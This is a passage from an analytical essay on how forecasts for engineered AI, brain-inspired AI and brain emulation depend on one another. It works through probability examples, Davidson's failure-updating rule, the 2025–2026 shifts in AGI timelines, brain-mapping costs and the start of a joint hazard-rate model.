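The other routes raise the total probability of human-level AI only if the leading route fails. The amount they add is the probability that the leading route fails, multiplied by the probability that at least one other route succeeds given that failure.

Suppose engineered AI has a 90% chance of reaching human level by some date, brain-inspired AI has a 10% chance and emulation has a 5% chance, all independent. The chance that at least one of the last two succeeds is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. They raise the total only if engineered AI fails, so they add 0.1 × 14.5%, or about 1.5 percentage points, for a total of about 91.5%. If half of engineered AI's chance of failure comes from an obstacle that would also stop the other two, they add only about 0.8 points.

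The effect on the date is small too. If engineered AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is 3.1 years. Adding two independent routes, each with a 1% chance per year, shortens the median wait by about three months.

The other two routes matter more if engineered AI is less likely to succeed. If its chance is only 40% and the other figures stay the same, they add 8.7 points instead of 1.5. They also matter more over longer periods, if slow progress adds up. Suppose that by 2100 the chance that at least one of them succeeds has grown to 50%, and engineered AI still has a 10% chance of having failed. If the failures are independent, the other routes add 5 points. The gain could be smaller in practice, because some of the possible reasons for engineered AI's failure would also stop the other routes.

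## What does a stall on one route say about the others?

If engineered AI stopped improving, the outlook for the other routes would depend mostly on why. Intelligence might be harder to reproduce by any method than people had thought, which would make every route less promising. Or the obstacle might be specific to engineered AI, in which case the outlook for the other routes would change little.

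A stall can also change how fast the other routes move. Investors and researchers who give up on one approach may switch to another and speed it up. Or they may decide the whole field was a mistake and leave, so the other routes lose money and students even though nothing is wrong with them.

### Two routes in an easy or a hard world

Suppose there are two routes, A and B, and the world is equally likely to be "easy" or "hard". In a hard world, intelligence is difficult to reproduce by either route. By some future date, A succeeds with probability 80% in an easy world and 20% in a hard one, while B succeeds with probability 40% in an easy world and 10% in a hard one. Within each world, the routes succeed or fail independently. Averaged over the two worlds, A has a 50% chance of succeeding by that date and B has a 25% chance.

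Now a forecaster learns that A has failed but learns nothing about B. A fails in 20% of easy worlds and 80% of hard ones, so the probability that the world is easy drops from 50% to 20%. B's chance of success is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 16%.

B's chance of coming first rises, however. Before the news, there was an 8% chance that only B would succeed by the date and a 17% chance that both routes would. If B would have come first in a quarter of the cases where both succeed, its chance of coming first was 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.17, or 12.25%. With A ruled out, B comes first whenever it succeeds, so its chance rises to 16%. But the chance that either route produces human-level AI by the date has fallen from 58% to 16%.

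If people foresee A's failure early enough, they can move A's money and staff to B. Suppose this raises B's chance of success to 0.6 in an easy world and 0.2 in a hard one. With a 0.2 probability that the world is easy, B's overall chance becomes 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%, which is higher than before A failed. If funders instead abandon the whole field and halve B's original chance in each world, its overall chance is 8%.

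| What happens | B's chance of success by the date | B's chance of being first by the date |
|---|---|---|
| No news about A | 25% | 12.25% |
| A fails for a reason unrelated to B | 25% | 25% |
| A fails, which suggests a hard world | 16% | 16% |
| The same, and A's resources move to B | 28% | 28% |
| The same, but funders leave the whole field | 8% | 8% |

The shift of resources must multiply B's chances by about 1.6 just to offset the bad news and bring them back to 25%.

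A stall is also weaker evidence than a failure, because a stalled route may recover. Suppose route A goes through a two-year stall in 30% of easy worlds and 60% of hard ones. Seeing such a stall lowers the chance of an easy world from a half to a third, and route B's chance from 25% to 20%. If half of all reported stalls are measurement errors that are equally common in both worlds, a reported stall lowers B's chance only to 22.5%.

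### How far years of failure should lower a forecast

Forecasters rarely know how often a route would fail in an easy or a hard world. They may know only that people have tried for many years without success. Davidson (2021) gives a rule for that situation. The forecaster starts with a probability of 1/*N* that the first year of serious research succeeds. After *n* failed years, the probability for the next year is

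1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* reflects how confident the forecaster was in the starting figure. A high *v* means that failure changes the estimate slowly. Davidson calls it the number of "virtual successes", because the starting belief works like a record of earlier trials that included *v* successes.

With *v* = 1, a starting yearly chance of 1/100 falls to 1/150 after 50 failed years and 1/200 after 100. Davidson prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1 because values outside that range give odd results. With *v* = 0.1, the chance falls to 1/600 after 50 failed years, even though 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is about 1/100. With *v* = 10, it falls only to 1/110 after 100 failed years, even though the starting estimate gave just a 37% chance of failing for that long.

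Failure lowers people's estimate of the chance of success more if that estimate was high to begin with. In Davidson's example, a visitor to an unfamiliar country sees no rain for ten days. If the visitor initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60.

The same applies to forecasts of human-level AI. Three more years without engineered AI would barely change the forecast of someone who gives it a 1 in 300 chance each year. But someone who gives it a 1 in 3 chance of arriving in 2027 should, by the same formula, lower the yearly chance to 1 in 6 if it has not arrived by the end of 2029. That person would also have more reason to suspect a difficulty that affects the other routes.

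Davidson counts only years of sustained research as trials. In another version of the model, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent so far counts as one trial. If a field has 10,000 researcher-years behind it, 2,000 people working for another year add about 18 trials, while 100 people add one. A stall after many researchers leave is therefore weak evidence that the problem is hard. This matters for emulation, because researchers have failed for forty years to emulate a worm, but the field has never had many people working on it.

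Long failure also makes it somewhat more likely that a route can never work. Davidson's central estimate starts with a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible. Seventy years of failure since 1956 would raise that chance to about 12% if the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, or to about 16% if it was 1/100.

The rule's main weakness, which Davidson acknowledges, is that it doesn't account for how close a field is to its goal or how fast it is moving. After seventy years of failure, it gives the same estimate whether the latest systems can barely play checkers or can finish a week's worth of programming. Good evidence about capabilities should therefore outweigh the rule where it exists, as it now does for engineered AI. The rule is more useful for emulation, because nobody knows how far that field is from its goal.

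### Neural networks after symbolic AI

From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules and the computer reasons with them. The programs did well on narrow problems but failed outside them, and every new subject needed more handwritten rules. Funders lost patience in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for "expert systems", which applied a specialist's rules.

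Many funders concluded that AI researchers in general had promised too much, and their cuts also hurt those who did not work on handwritten rules. A smaller group thought that writing rules by hand was the problem and that machines should learn from examples instead.

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks, which learn from examples, cannot compute certain simple functions if they have only one layer of adjustable connections. Many people hastily took this as evidence against neural networks in general, although networks with more layers can compute those functions. Interest returned in the mid-1980s, when researchers popularised a practical way to train the extra layers.

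Neural networks eventually succeeded where symbolic AI had not, so the main obstacle was specific to symbolic AI. But they didn't succeed until about 2012, largely because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1990. Someone who lowered the odds that neural networks would succeed in 1990 because symbolic AI was struggling would have seemed right for twenty years before turning out to be badly wrong.

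Very little of the eventual success came from resources that symbolic AI had freed up. The graphics chips came from the video game industry, and much of the data came from the internet. Symbolic AI did stall, since adding more rules did not produce general ability, but handwritten programs kept improving at some tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

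### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, aiming to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project took on related goals in 2013, with about €1 billion to spend over a decade.

Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected. One of the project's published models has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% as many as a rat has. Critics still cite the project, along with the lack of a digital worm, as a reason to dismiss emulation.

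During the same years, machine learning went from labelling photographs to holding conversations and writing software. It would have been a serious mistake to become more pessimistic about engineered AI because the brain simulations were behind schedule. The simulations lacked data about how real neurons connect, so the modellers had to guess most of the wiring, but machine learning does not need that information.

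The shortfall is weak evidence even about emulation. Without a wiring diagram, the projects were almost certain to miss their most ambitious goals whether or not emulation is feasible. Suppose they had a 2% chance of success if emulation is feasible and none if it isn't. Their failure would then lower the probability that emulation is feasible only from 50% to about 49.5%.

The projects fell short of their goals, but the field kept making progress. Schons notes that when Blue Brain started, there was not even a computer model of a worm. By 2025, researchers had modelled the whole brain of a fruit fly. The number of simulated neurons would not have shown the projects' shortfall, because it mostly depends on the size of the computer.

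### The pessimism of 2025 and its reversal

In early 2025, many people in AI expected human-level AI within a few years. OpenAI had just released its first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering and were much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. By autumn the mood had changed. Forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI from July 2031 at the start of the year to November 2033 about a year later, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

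Wiblin traces the change to several disappointments. AI companies had trained the reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and the skills mostly failed to carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, despite many people's hopes. Analysts also estimated that more than two-thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think. Going from no thinking time to a minute was practical, but the world did not have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use.

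Training by trial and error also looked inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and then learn only whether its final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, estimated that a model might learn a millionth as much per unit of computing power this way as it does with the older method of predicting the next word.

Many people also thought AI would need an ability it lacked before it could do whole jobs. The most popular candidate was continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job through experience, as a new employee does.

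In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying the newest ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or the other abilities that AI supposedly lacked. Instead, more data, computing power and trial-and-error training had made errors rare enough that programmers could hand over whole projects.

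FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares published predictions. Only one of its forecasters moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 did. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers was likely in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews had helped spread the pessimism of 2025, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

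Capabilities had not stalled in 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, had risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as in the preceding years. Wiblin notes that other analyses show a smaller acceleration, but that in even the most pessimistic one, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic began in October 2025, the month of Karpathy's complaint.

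Some of the apparent slowdown came from measurement. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in April 2026 partly because METR's revised time-horizon measure showed a faster trend. The argument about cost, a major reason for expecting a slowdown, also weakened. In January, Wiblin had warned that AI agents might soon cost as much as the people they replaced. By July he had partly withdrawn the warning, because Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that on METR's tasks the cost of a successful AI run stayed at around 3% of the human cost. This is only one analysis, and it covers only one set of tasks.

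The pessimists of 2025 were right that AI was weak at messy work. In 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired staff and dealt with Swedish officials, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés lose money, so the balance is weak evidence by itself, but few human managers would make the kind of mistakes the AI made. The pessimists were wrong, however, to expect this weakness to slow progress on software.

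FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to become more optimistic next month has a reason to become more optimistic today. Forecasters who lengthen their timelines after a disappointing product, while benchmarks stay on trend, can expect to reverse much of the change later.

The episode provided almost no evidence about the other routes. The obstacles people named were the limits of trial-and-error training and chip shortages, neither of which affects brain scanning much. The delay was also too short to change the order in which the routes would arrive. In October 2025, when pessimism was near its peak, the Metaculus forecast gave brain emulation about a 1% chance of coming first.

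### Would a plateau in language models delay everything?

A lasting plateau would be more serious than the disappointments of 2025. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He thinks it could take longer if current AI is unsuited to many jobs in ways that its other faults now hide, if it needs a better form of memory, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress more than he expects.

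One reason to think such a plateau would delay human-level AI on every route is that language models account for most of the chance of an early arrival. If they stop improving, no other programme is far enough along to replace them within a few years. Another reason is that other learning methods would lose much of their funding. Large technology companies are spending perhaps $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, mainly because they expect language models to earn it back.

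Timing could make this worse. Until now, the AI industry has grown by taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from the rest of the economy. Wiblin calculates that at current growth rates the industry will be using a very large share of all three by about 2032, and the next model might cost a trillion dollars to train. After that, the industry could grow only as new chip factories were built. A new learning method discovered in 2035 would therefore not benefit from the rapid growth in computing power that helped language models.

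The usual reply is that AI companies have run into limits before and have always found something else to scale up. They first trained models on ever more text to predict the next word. When the gains shrank, they used human feedback to turn the models into helpful assistants, and later they added thinking time and trial-and-error training. The returns on each method fell, but overall progress continued. Wiblin finds this persuasive enough to doubt his own explanation of the 2025 pessimism, though he says nobody knows whether the companies will find another method to scale up.

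Laplace's rule of succession, the starting point for Davidson's model, turns this record into a rough probability that the next attempt works. For someone who begins with no opinion about the chance of success, that probability is (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). Three successes in three attempts give 4/5, or 80%. The chance that the next two attempts both work is 4/5 × 5/6, or 67%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because people remember the methods that worked and forget the ones that didn't.

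In each case, the companies kept the language model and changed how they trained or used it. That is good evidence that language models will survive when any one training method stops producing gains. But the reply also depends on a different kind of learning system taking over quickly if language models themselves reach a limit, and the record is much weaker evidence for that. Neural networks took decades to replace symbolic AI. A similar change would probably be faster now, because there are many more researchers and a plateau would leave them with a large stock of cheap chips. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an older AI chip rose 50% in the first half of 2026 because of high demand, and a collapse in demand would push it back down.

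A plateau of a year or two in language models would probably delay human-level AI by about that long, or less. If they stopped improving for good around 2030, the delay could easily be a decade or more, because the approach that replaced them would have to scale up when money and chips were harder to add.

The effect of a stall in language models on the brain-based routes would depend on its cause. Language models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. If that caused the stall, it would not be evidence against brain-inspired AI or emulation, because brains already learn from fewer examples. It would also give companies a reason to fund neuroscience. According to Schons, the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, excluding medical research. By comparison, one percent of this year's spending on AI infrastructure would be $6 billion.

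However, most of that money would probably disappear rather than move to neuroscience, since investors provide it in the hope of profits that neuroscience can't offer soon. Some people would move more easily. Machine learning engineers could improve the software that traces neurons, but they could do little to speed up the laboratory work.

Emulation is also so far behind that only a very long delay to engineered AI would help it come first. If a plateau moved engineered AI from 2033 to 2043, then under Sandberg's model emulation would still have only a few percent chance of arriving by then.

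## What does progress on one route say about the others?

Progress on one route can change the forecast for another, because it may show that intelligence is easier to reproduce than people thought. It can also directly speed up work on the other route by supplying tools, data or ideas.

The earlier example can be reversed so that route A succeeds early, when route B still has almost all of its time left. Route A has an 80% chance of success in an easy world and a 20% chance in a hard one, while route B has 40% and 10%. After A succeeds, the probability that the world is easy rises from 50% to 80%, and B's chance of success rises from 25% to 34%, although B can no longer come first. If A's success also yields tools that raise B's chance by half in each world, B's overall chance becomes 51%.

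Even a forecaster who was certain that the world is easy would give B only a 40% chance, so further good news about A would add little. Better tools can raise B's probability above 40%.

### What machine learning's success shows about the brain

Since about 2012, a few general training methods have produced programs that recognise images, translate and write software, with very little knowledge put in by hand. This makes it more plausible that brains also get much of their ability from a few general learning rules, rather than from thousands of separate mechanisms that evolution added one at a time. If so, the builders of brain-inspired AI have fewer principles to find.

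Those principles may still be hard to find. The brain learns from far fewer examples than a language model needs, and machine learning has not matched whatever method the brain uses. Success with one kind of learning is weak evidence about how long it will take to discover another.

Progress in language models lends even less support to brain emulation. The artificial neurons in a language model add up their inputs and pass on a number, so intelligent behaviour evidently doesn't require the chemistry of real cells. But an emulation has to reproduce what one particular brain does. If a person's memories depend on the chemistry inside synapses, an emulation without that chemistry will lose them.

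Machine learning's success is also not evidence about whether microscopes can capture the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Computing was not the main obstacle even for small animals. Schons points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has, and there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a computer can do everything a human mind does and, if that is true, sees a 40% chance that emulation's other requirements will be met. The chance that emulation will ever work is then 36%. If the success of language models raises the 90% to 99%, emulation's chance rises only to about 40%.

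### Why emulation research might produce brain-inspired AI first

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for two technologies whose timing is predictably linked, so that developing one tends to lead to the other. The other may be a step developers have to take first, or an application so obvious that somebody is bound to build it next.

Bostrom thought brain-inspired AI was probably a step on the way to emulation. In his essay for The Conversation, he expected a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind to come next, and a faithful copy of a person only later.

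Emulation researchers will have partial results long before they can emulate a whole brain. They may accurately model one type of neuron, then a circuit, then a region, while other parts are still missing or wrong. AI developers might find these partial models useful, even though none would be a copy of a person. For example, a good model of how the brain stores a memory after a single experience could help a program learn from fewer examples, even if nobody had scanned the rest of the brain.

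Missing data could also push emulation projects toward brain-inspired AI. When modellers cannot measure a value, they can set it by training the model on a task until it performs well. Some models of the fruit fly's visual system already combine a real wiring diagram with values found this way. These values work, but they may not match the animal's own. The more a project relies on this method, the closer its product comes to brain-inspired AI, a capable machine with a partly brain-like design.

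Bostrom considered the strength of the coupling between emulation and AI debatable. An AI designer would benefit most from a theory of how the brain produces thought, but emulation doesn't require one.

A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, considered whether to speed up emulation research. According to its report, participants thought brain-inspired AI was likely to come before emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes its conclusion that humanity should not accelerate the technology behind emulation. The deciding argument was that work on emulation would, if anything, make machine superintelligence arrive sooner. The participants reached this view even though they gave only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if engineered AI came first.

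The workshop is good evidence of how people concerned about AI reasoned in 2011, but weak evidence about whether emulation research speeds up AI. Its report acknowledged "many shortcomings" in how it had collected the participants' judgments, and nobody had measured a case of such a speedup. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), an announcement of a later workshop, says people had worried that the neuroscience behind emulation might boost AI without making it safer, but had not reached a consensus.

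One reader of the 2011 report objected that a working model of a neuron does not put anyone close to brain-inspired AI, just as transistors do not put anyone close to ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. The reply is reasonable, but the brain helps designers as an example only if they can tell which of its features matter.

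### Learning rules and what they learn

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects brain-inspired AI to arrive before emulation. He argues that most of the human brain, including the cortex, learns almost everything it knows from scratch. If so, the learning rules would be much simpler than the adult brain they produce, and researchers could understand them without being able to copy anyone's brain. Similarly, a short machine learning program can train a model that contains billions of values.

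A rough comparison supports him. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information and has to describe the whole body. Recording an adult brain's wiring takes about two petabytes, more than two million times as much. Most of the detail in the wiring must therefore come from growth and experience. But a compact set of rules can be very hard to discover. For example, researchers have made slow progress in understanding how synapses change over hours and days.

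The order would also depend on what researchers still lacked when they found the rules. If scanners were not ready, emulation would have to wait, but developers could build an untrained brain-like network and teach it. If scanners and computers were already good enough, emulation might arrive first, because a scanned adult brain would already contain what the person had learned. A detailed brain model could probably run at most about five times faster than a real brain, because its parts have to exchange signals every tenth of a millisecond. At that speed, twenty years of upbringing would take four years.

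In Sandberg's model, neuroscience is the last requirement to arrive in 35% of the cases where emulation succeeds, so the other requirements for emulation are already met by then. But developers of brain-inspired AI can simplify the neurons and train a network much faster, so brain-inspired AI is likely, though not certain, to come before emulation.

### Tools that help emulation more

How closely progress on one route is tied to progress on another also depends on the kind of research. Byrnes favours mapping the brain's wiring because it advances emulation without requiring anyone to work out the learning algorithm. Eth makes a similar case for nanoscale probes that could monitor synapses in a living brain.

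Eth accepts that such probes would also help brain-inspired AI catch up with engineered AI. But he expects emulation and brain-inspired AI to arrive fairly close together, because they share so much science, and engineered AI to arrive at a time further from both. A small boost from the probes could therefore change whether emulation or brain-inspired AI comes first without being enough for brain-inspired AI to catch up with engineered AI.

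For example, suppose that without probes brain-inspired AI would arrive 15 years after engineered AI, and emulation 17 years after it. If probes bring brain-inspired AI forward by three years and emulation by six, emulation arrives before brain-inspired AI, but both still arrive more than a decade after engineered AI.

The weakness in this argument is that probes might reveal what brain-inspired AI lacks. A device that records synapses changing in a living animal would be one of the best ways to discover the brain's learning rules. Eth is right that builders of brain-inspired AI could manage without many cellular details, but details of how synapses change could be the most useful to them. Wiring maps are a safer example of a tool that favours emulation, because they show the result of learning much more clearly than the process.

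Because engineered AI is now ahead, probes would mostly affect which route comes second, unless engineered AI stalls for decades. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the *Superintelligence Reading Group*'s notes on the chapter, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who expect it to arrive at about the same time as engineered AI. Few forecasters now expect the two to arrive that close together.

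### How much emulation could help engineered AI

Engineered AI has borrowed from the study of brains and behaviour before. The artificial neuron began as a simplified model of a real one, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on experiments with animals. Both were broad ideas that came from work much less detailed than today's brain maps.

More neuroscience would probably do little to speed up engineered AI now, because engineered AI is moving so quickly without it. By one estimate, the world spends roughly $500 million a year on basic neuroscience, so an extra $100 million would buy almost two and a half months of progress at the current rate. If neuroscience supplied 5% of the progress in engineered AI, a generous assumption, the extra money would bring engineered AI forward by about four days. A breakthrough could bring it forward by much more, but nobody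 can count on one.

If neuroscientists found a much better learning rule, the large AI companies would be best placed to use it because they have the chips, engineers and data. Brain-inspired AI could then arrive quickly, but probably as a new version of an engineered system.

A finished emulation might be more useful, since researchers could pause it, copy it, change one synapse and run it again. Hanson doubted that inspecting emulations this way would even double the speed of ordinary AI research. He thought ordinary AI was centuries away, so even at twice the speed, emulations would be the only human-level AI for a long time.

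Emulations could also work as AI researchers, but the first ones would need too much hardware to run in large numbers. Each would need roughly 20,000 of the advanced graphics chips that AI companies use. If the world has about 40 million such chips, running 2,000 emulations would use all of them and leave none for the AI systems the emulations were trying to build. Hanson's doubt about spillovers therefore looks reasonable, although his estimate of how long ordinary AI would take does not.

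### How machine learning makes brain maps cheaper

Spillovers in the opposite direction are already large. In the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain, proofreading made up 96% to 99% of the combined cost of imaging and proofreading.

Proofreading is expensive because one tracing error can make many connections wrong, and people have to find and correct it by hand. Software follows each neuron through a stack of thousands of images, and where a boundary is unclear, it may split one neuron in two or join two together. A single false join can give a neuron thousands of connections that it does not have.

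Proofreading a map of a mouse brain is largely a problem of recognising shapes in images, which machine learning does well. If Google's PATHFINDER tool cuts the whole $7–21 billion cost of proofreading by the same factor of 80 as it cuts the human labour, $88–263 million remains. Imaging, at $200–300 million, then makes up between 43% and 77% of the total. Even free proofreading would reduce that total by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.3, so the next improvement in tracing software would save much less than the last one did.

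Proofreading is still a huge problem at the scale of a human brain. PATHFINDER lets a proofreader cover about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, according to Schons. At that rate, checking a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would take 3,700 person-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large and would take almost nine million. Software would have to make proofreading another thousand times faster to bring that down to nine thousand.

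Software cannot do the physical work of scanning a brain. Technicians have to preserve the tissue with chemicals, slice or swell it, stain it and photograph all of it. The Wellcome plan needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years to image one mouse brain. With the same machines, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years. Robots and better cameras could speed this up, but someone would have to build them in large numbers. AI cannot recover information that the microscope never recorded, such as which receptors are at a synapse.

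Computer hardware is the only input that all three routes need directly, as Eth observed, and the AI industry now pays for most of its improvement. The benefit to emulation is limited here too. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics chips to simulate 86 billion simple neurons, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. The team had no human wiring diagram, so it estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. The team also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the usual number of synapses.

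### Competition for money and people

Machine learning also takes resources from the other routes. Brain mapping needs people who can train neural networks on enormous sets of images, and AI companies can pay those people much more. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so losing 25 of them would shrink the field by more than 5%.

Competition for chips matters less now, because emulation researchers don't yet have the data for a human-scale model. It could matter later, because running one human emulation for a year would cost about $350 million at $2 an hour per chip. That is roughly 70% of the estimated $500 million the world now spends each year on basic neuroscience.

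But success in AI also draws new supporters to emulation. The Foresight Institute reported in 2023 that forecasts that AI would arrive sooner had led some people to ask whether they could greatly speed up emulation, as a safer kind of machine intelligence. Schons took up the subject mainly for that reason. He has since become less sure that emulation could help, because AI is developing so quickly, and now puts more weight on emulation's value for medicine and basic science.

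New money for emulation would take time to have an effect, since laboratories have to hire and train staff, build equipment and learn to use it. If human-level AI is less than five years away, even a billion dollars today would probably not change much before then.

Machine learning has probably helped emulation more than it has hurt it so far. Losing some engineers hurts a small field, but those engineers probably could not have achieved an eightyfold saving without the methods that the AI industry developed. The net effect is less clear for brain-inspired AI, which competes for the same engineers and has no comparable bottleneck that better software could remove.

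### How soon emulation could follow human-level AI

Progress on one route would help the others most after engineered AI reached human level. Schons doubts that AI would speed up emulation much, which makes sense for AI that helps a small field with a small budget. Very capable AI with billions of dollars and thousands of machines could do much more in parallel, and the remaining time would depend mostly on steps that nobody can speed up.

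The following estimates assume that AI is far better than people at designing experiments and writing software, so that only physical work takes time:

| Step | Why it takes time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before each round of experiments | 3–12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse brain | A missing molecule or a wrong rule means another attempt | 2–4 months |
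| Scan a human brain | Chemical preparation takes weeks, and imaging takes longer | 2–4 months |

The steps are hard to reorder because researchers need some learning rules before they can run a meaningful test on a mouse, and a successful mouse test before they risk a human brain. Done in sequence, the steps take seven to twenty months. Overlapping some of them might save a few weeks, but almost every step would have to work on the first or second attempt to keep to that schedule. A year is therefore a reasonable minimum, and several years would not be surprising.

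Testing could easily take longer than the table allows. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for an hour and then change over weeks. If the emulation runs at five times human speed, researchers need more than two months to watch it live through one year. Careful researchers might also test an emulation of a monkey brain before a human one.

The schedule assumes that AI will not find a fundamentally better way to scan. This seems likely to be right for a living brain. Tracing synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres, while the finest MRI scans resolve about a tenth of a millimetre, which is more than 6,000 times coarser in each direction, or about 300 billion times by volume. Optical microscopes resolve finer detail than MRI, but tissue scatters light, so they work only to a depth of about a millimetre.

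The amount of information in a brain's wiring supports this assumption less than it seems to. The wiring holds about two petabytes, and moving that much out of living tissue in a month would take less than a gigabyte per second, which ordinary computer networks can carry. The harder problem is getting a signal out of each of 170 trillion synapses without damaging the brain, which nobody knows how to do.

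Scanning dead tissue has much more room for improvement. The images of a whole human brain would contain about 500,000 times as much data as the wiring diagram researchers want from them, so a method that collected less unnecessary detail could be far faster. Two other methods exist in early forms. Special X-ray imaging works without slicing the tissue, but so far only on tiny pieces. Genetic barcodes can label neurons so that DNA sequencing can reveal which ones connect, but researchers must first put the barcodes into the cells of a living brain.

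The schedule already depends on a better method than anyone has demonstrated. Scanning a human brain with the expansion microscopy that now shows synapses clearly enough would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes might reduce this to 16,000, but researchers have so far used them only at lower resolution. At that speed, a three-month scan would need 64,000 microscopes, whose parts would cost perhaps $4–8 billion. Factories could build the microscopes while other teams studied neurons.

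Even instant human scanning would save only two to four months, leaving five to sixteen for the work on neurons and the mouse. To get emulation within weeks, AI would also need a shortcut for the biology. It might simulate the molecules in a synapse instead of growing cells, but with current methods each simulated measurement costs at least a thousand times as much as a real one. It could also use living tissue that surgeons remove during brain operations, which is already mature. Either method would still need checks against real brains, so a gap of less than about three months is very unlikely.

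A longer gap is much easier to imagine, because human-level AI would remove most of the commercial reason to build emulations. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run at five times human speed would cost $8,000 per hour of human-equivalent thinking, compared with perhaps $200 for a highly paid human expert. Engineered AI would have to cost less than people to be useful for most work, so it would also cost far less than an emulation. Some people would still want copies of themselves, and governments or charities might pay for emulations for research, but none of them would necessarily hurry.

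If emulation does follow soon after engineered AI, its date depends mostly on when engineered AI arrives. Suppose emulation would arrive in 2064 without help, but human-level AI would cut the remaining wait to five years. If engineered AI arrived in 2032, emulation would follow in 2037. Delaying engineered AI to 2042 would push emulation back to 2047, but it would also give emulation ten more years in which an unexpected breakthrough could let it arrive first.

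## What must a dependency model contain?

If human-level AI could bring emulation forward by decades, separate forecasts for the two routes can easily contradict each other. A dependency model forecasts them together, so that news about one changes the odds for the other in a consistent way. The simplest way to build one is to start with a model that is too crude and add one feature at a time. The rates below are invented and cover only engineered AI and emulation.

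### Routes that have nothing to do with each other

Suppose engineered AI has a constant hazard rate *a* of 10% a year and emulation has a constant rate *b* of 1%. If arrivals can happen at any moment, so that exact ties are negligible, engineered AI comes first with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) = 0.10/0.11, or 91%. The median wait for the first arrival is 6.3 years.

A forecaster who used this model would learn nothing from waiting. Under the model, there is only a 4% chance that neither route arrives within 30 years. If neither did, the forecaster would still use a rate of 10% for engineered AI in the following year, even though any sensible person would by then suspect that the rate had been wrong from the start.

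The formula also assumes that one of the routes eventually arrives. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, points out that a catastrophe could prevent the kinds of digital minds that would take longest to build. If an event that ends all AI research has a rate of 1% a year, engineered AI's chance of coming first falls to 83%, emulation's is 8%, and the chance that neither arrives is 8%.

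### A difficulty that both routes share

To let the forecaster learn, the model multiplies both hazard rates by the same unknown number, *Z*. *Z* is low if intelligence is hard to reproduce and high if it is easy. This replaces the earlier example's two worlds with a continuous range. Suppose *Z* follows a gamma distribution, a standard family of distributions over positive numbers, with a mean of 1 and a variance of *v*. A larger *v* means the forecaster is less sure how hard the problem is.

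For any given *Z*, the chance that neither route has arrived after *t* years is e^(−*Z*(*a* + *b*)*t*). Low values of *Z* make a long wait more likely, so a long wait makes low values more plausible. Bayes' rule gives another gamma distribution, with a mean of

1 / (1 + *v*(*a* + *b*)*t*)

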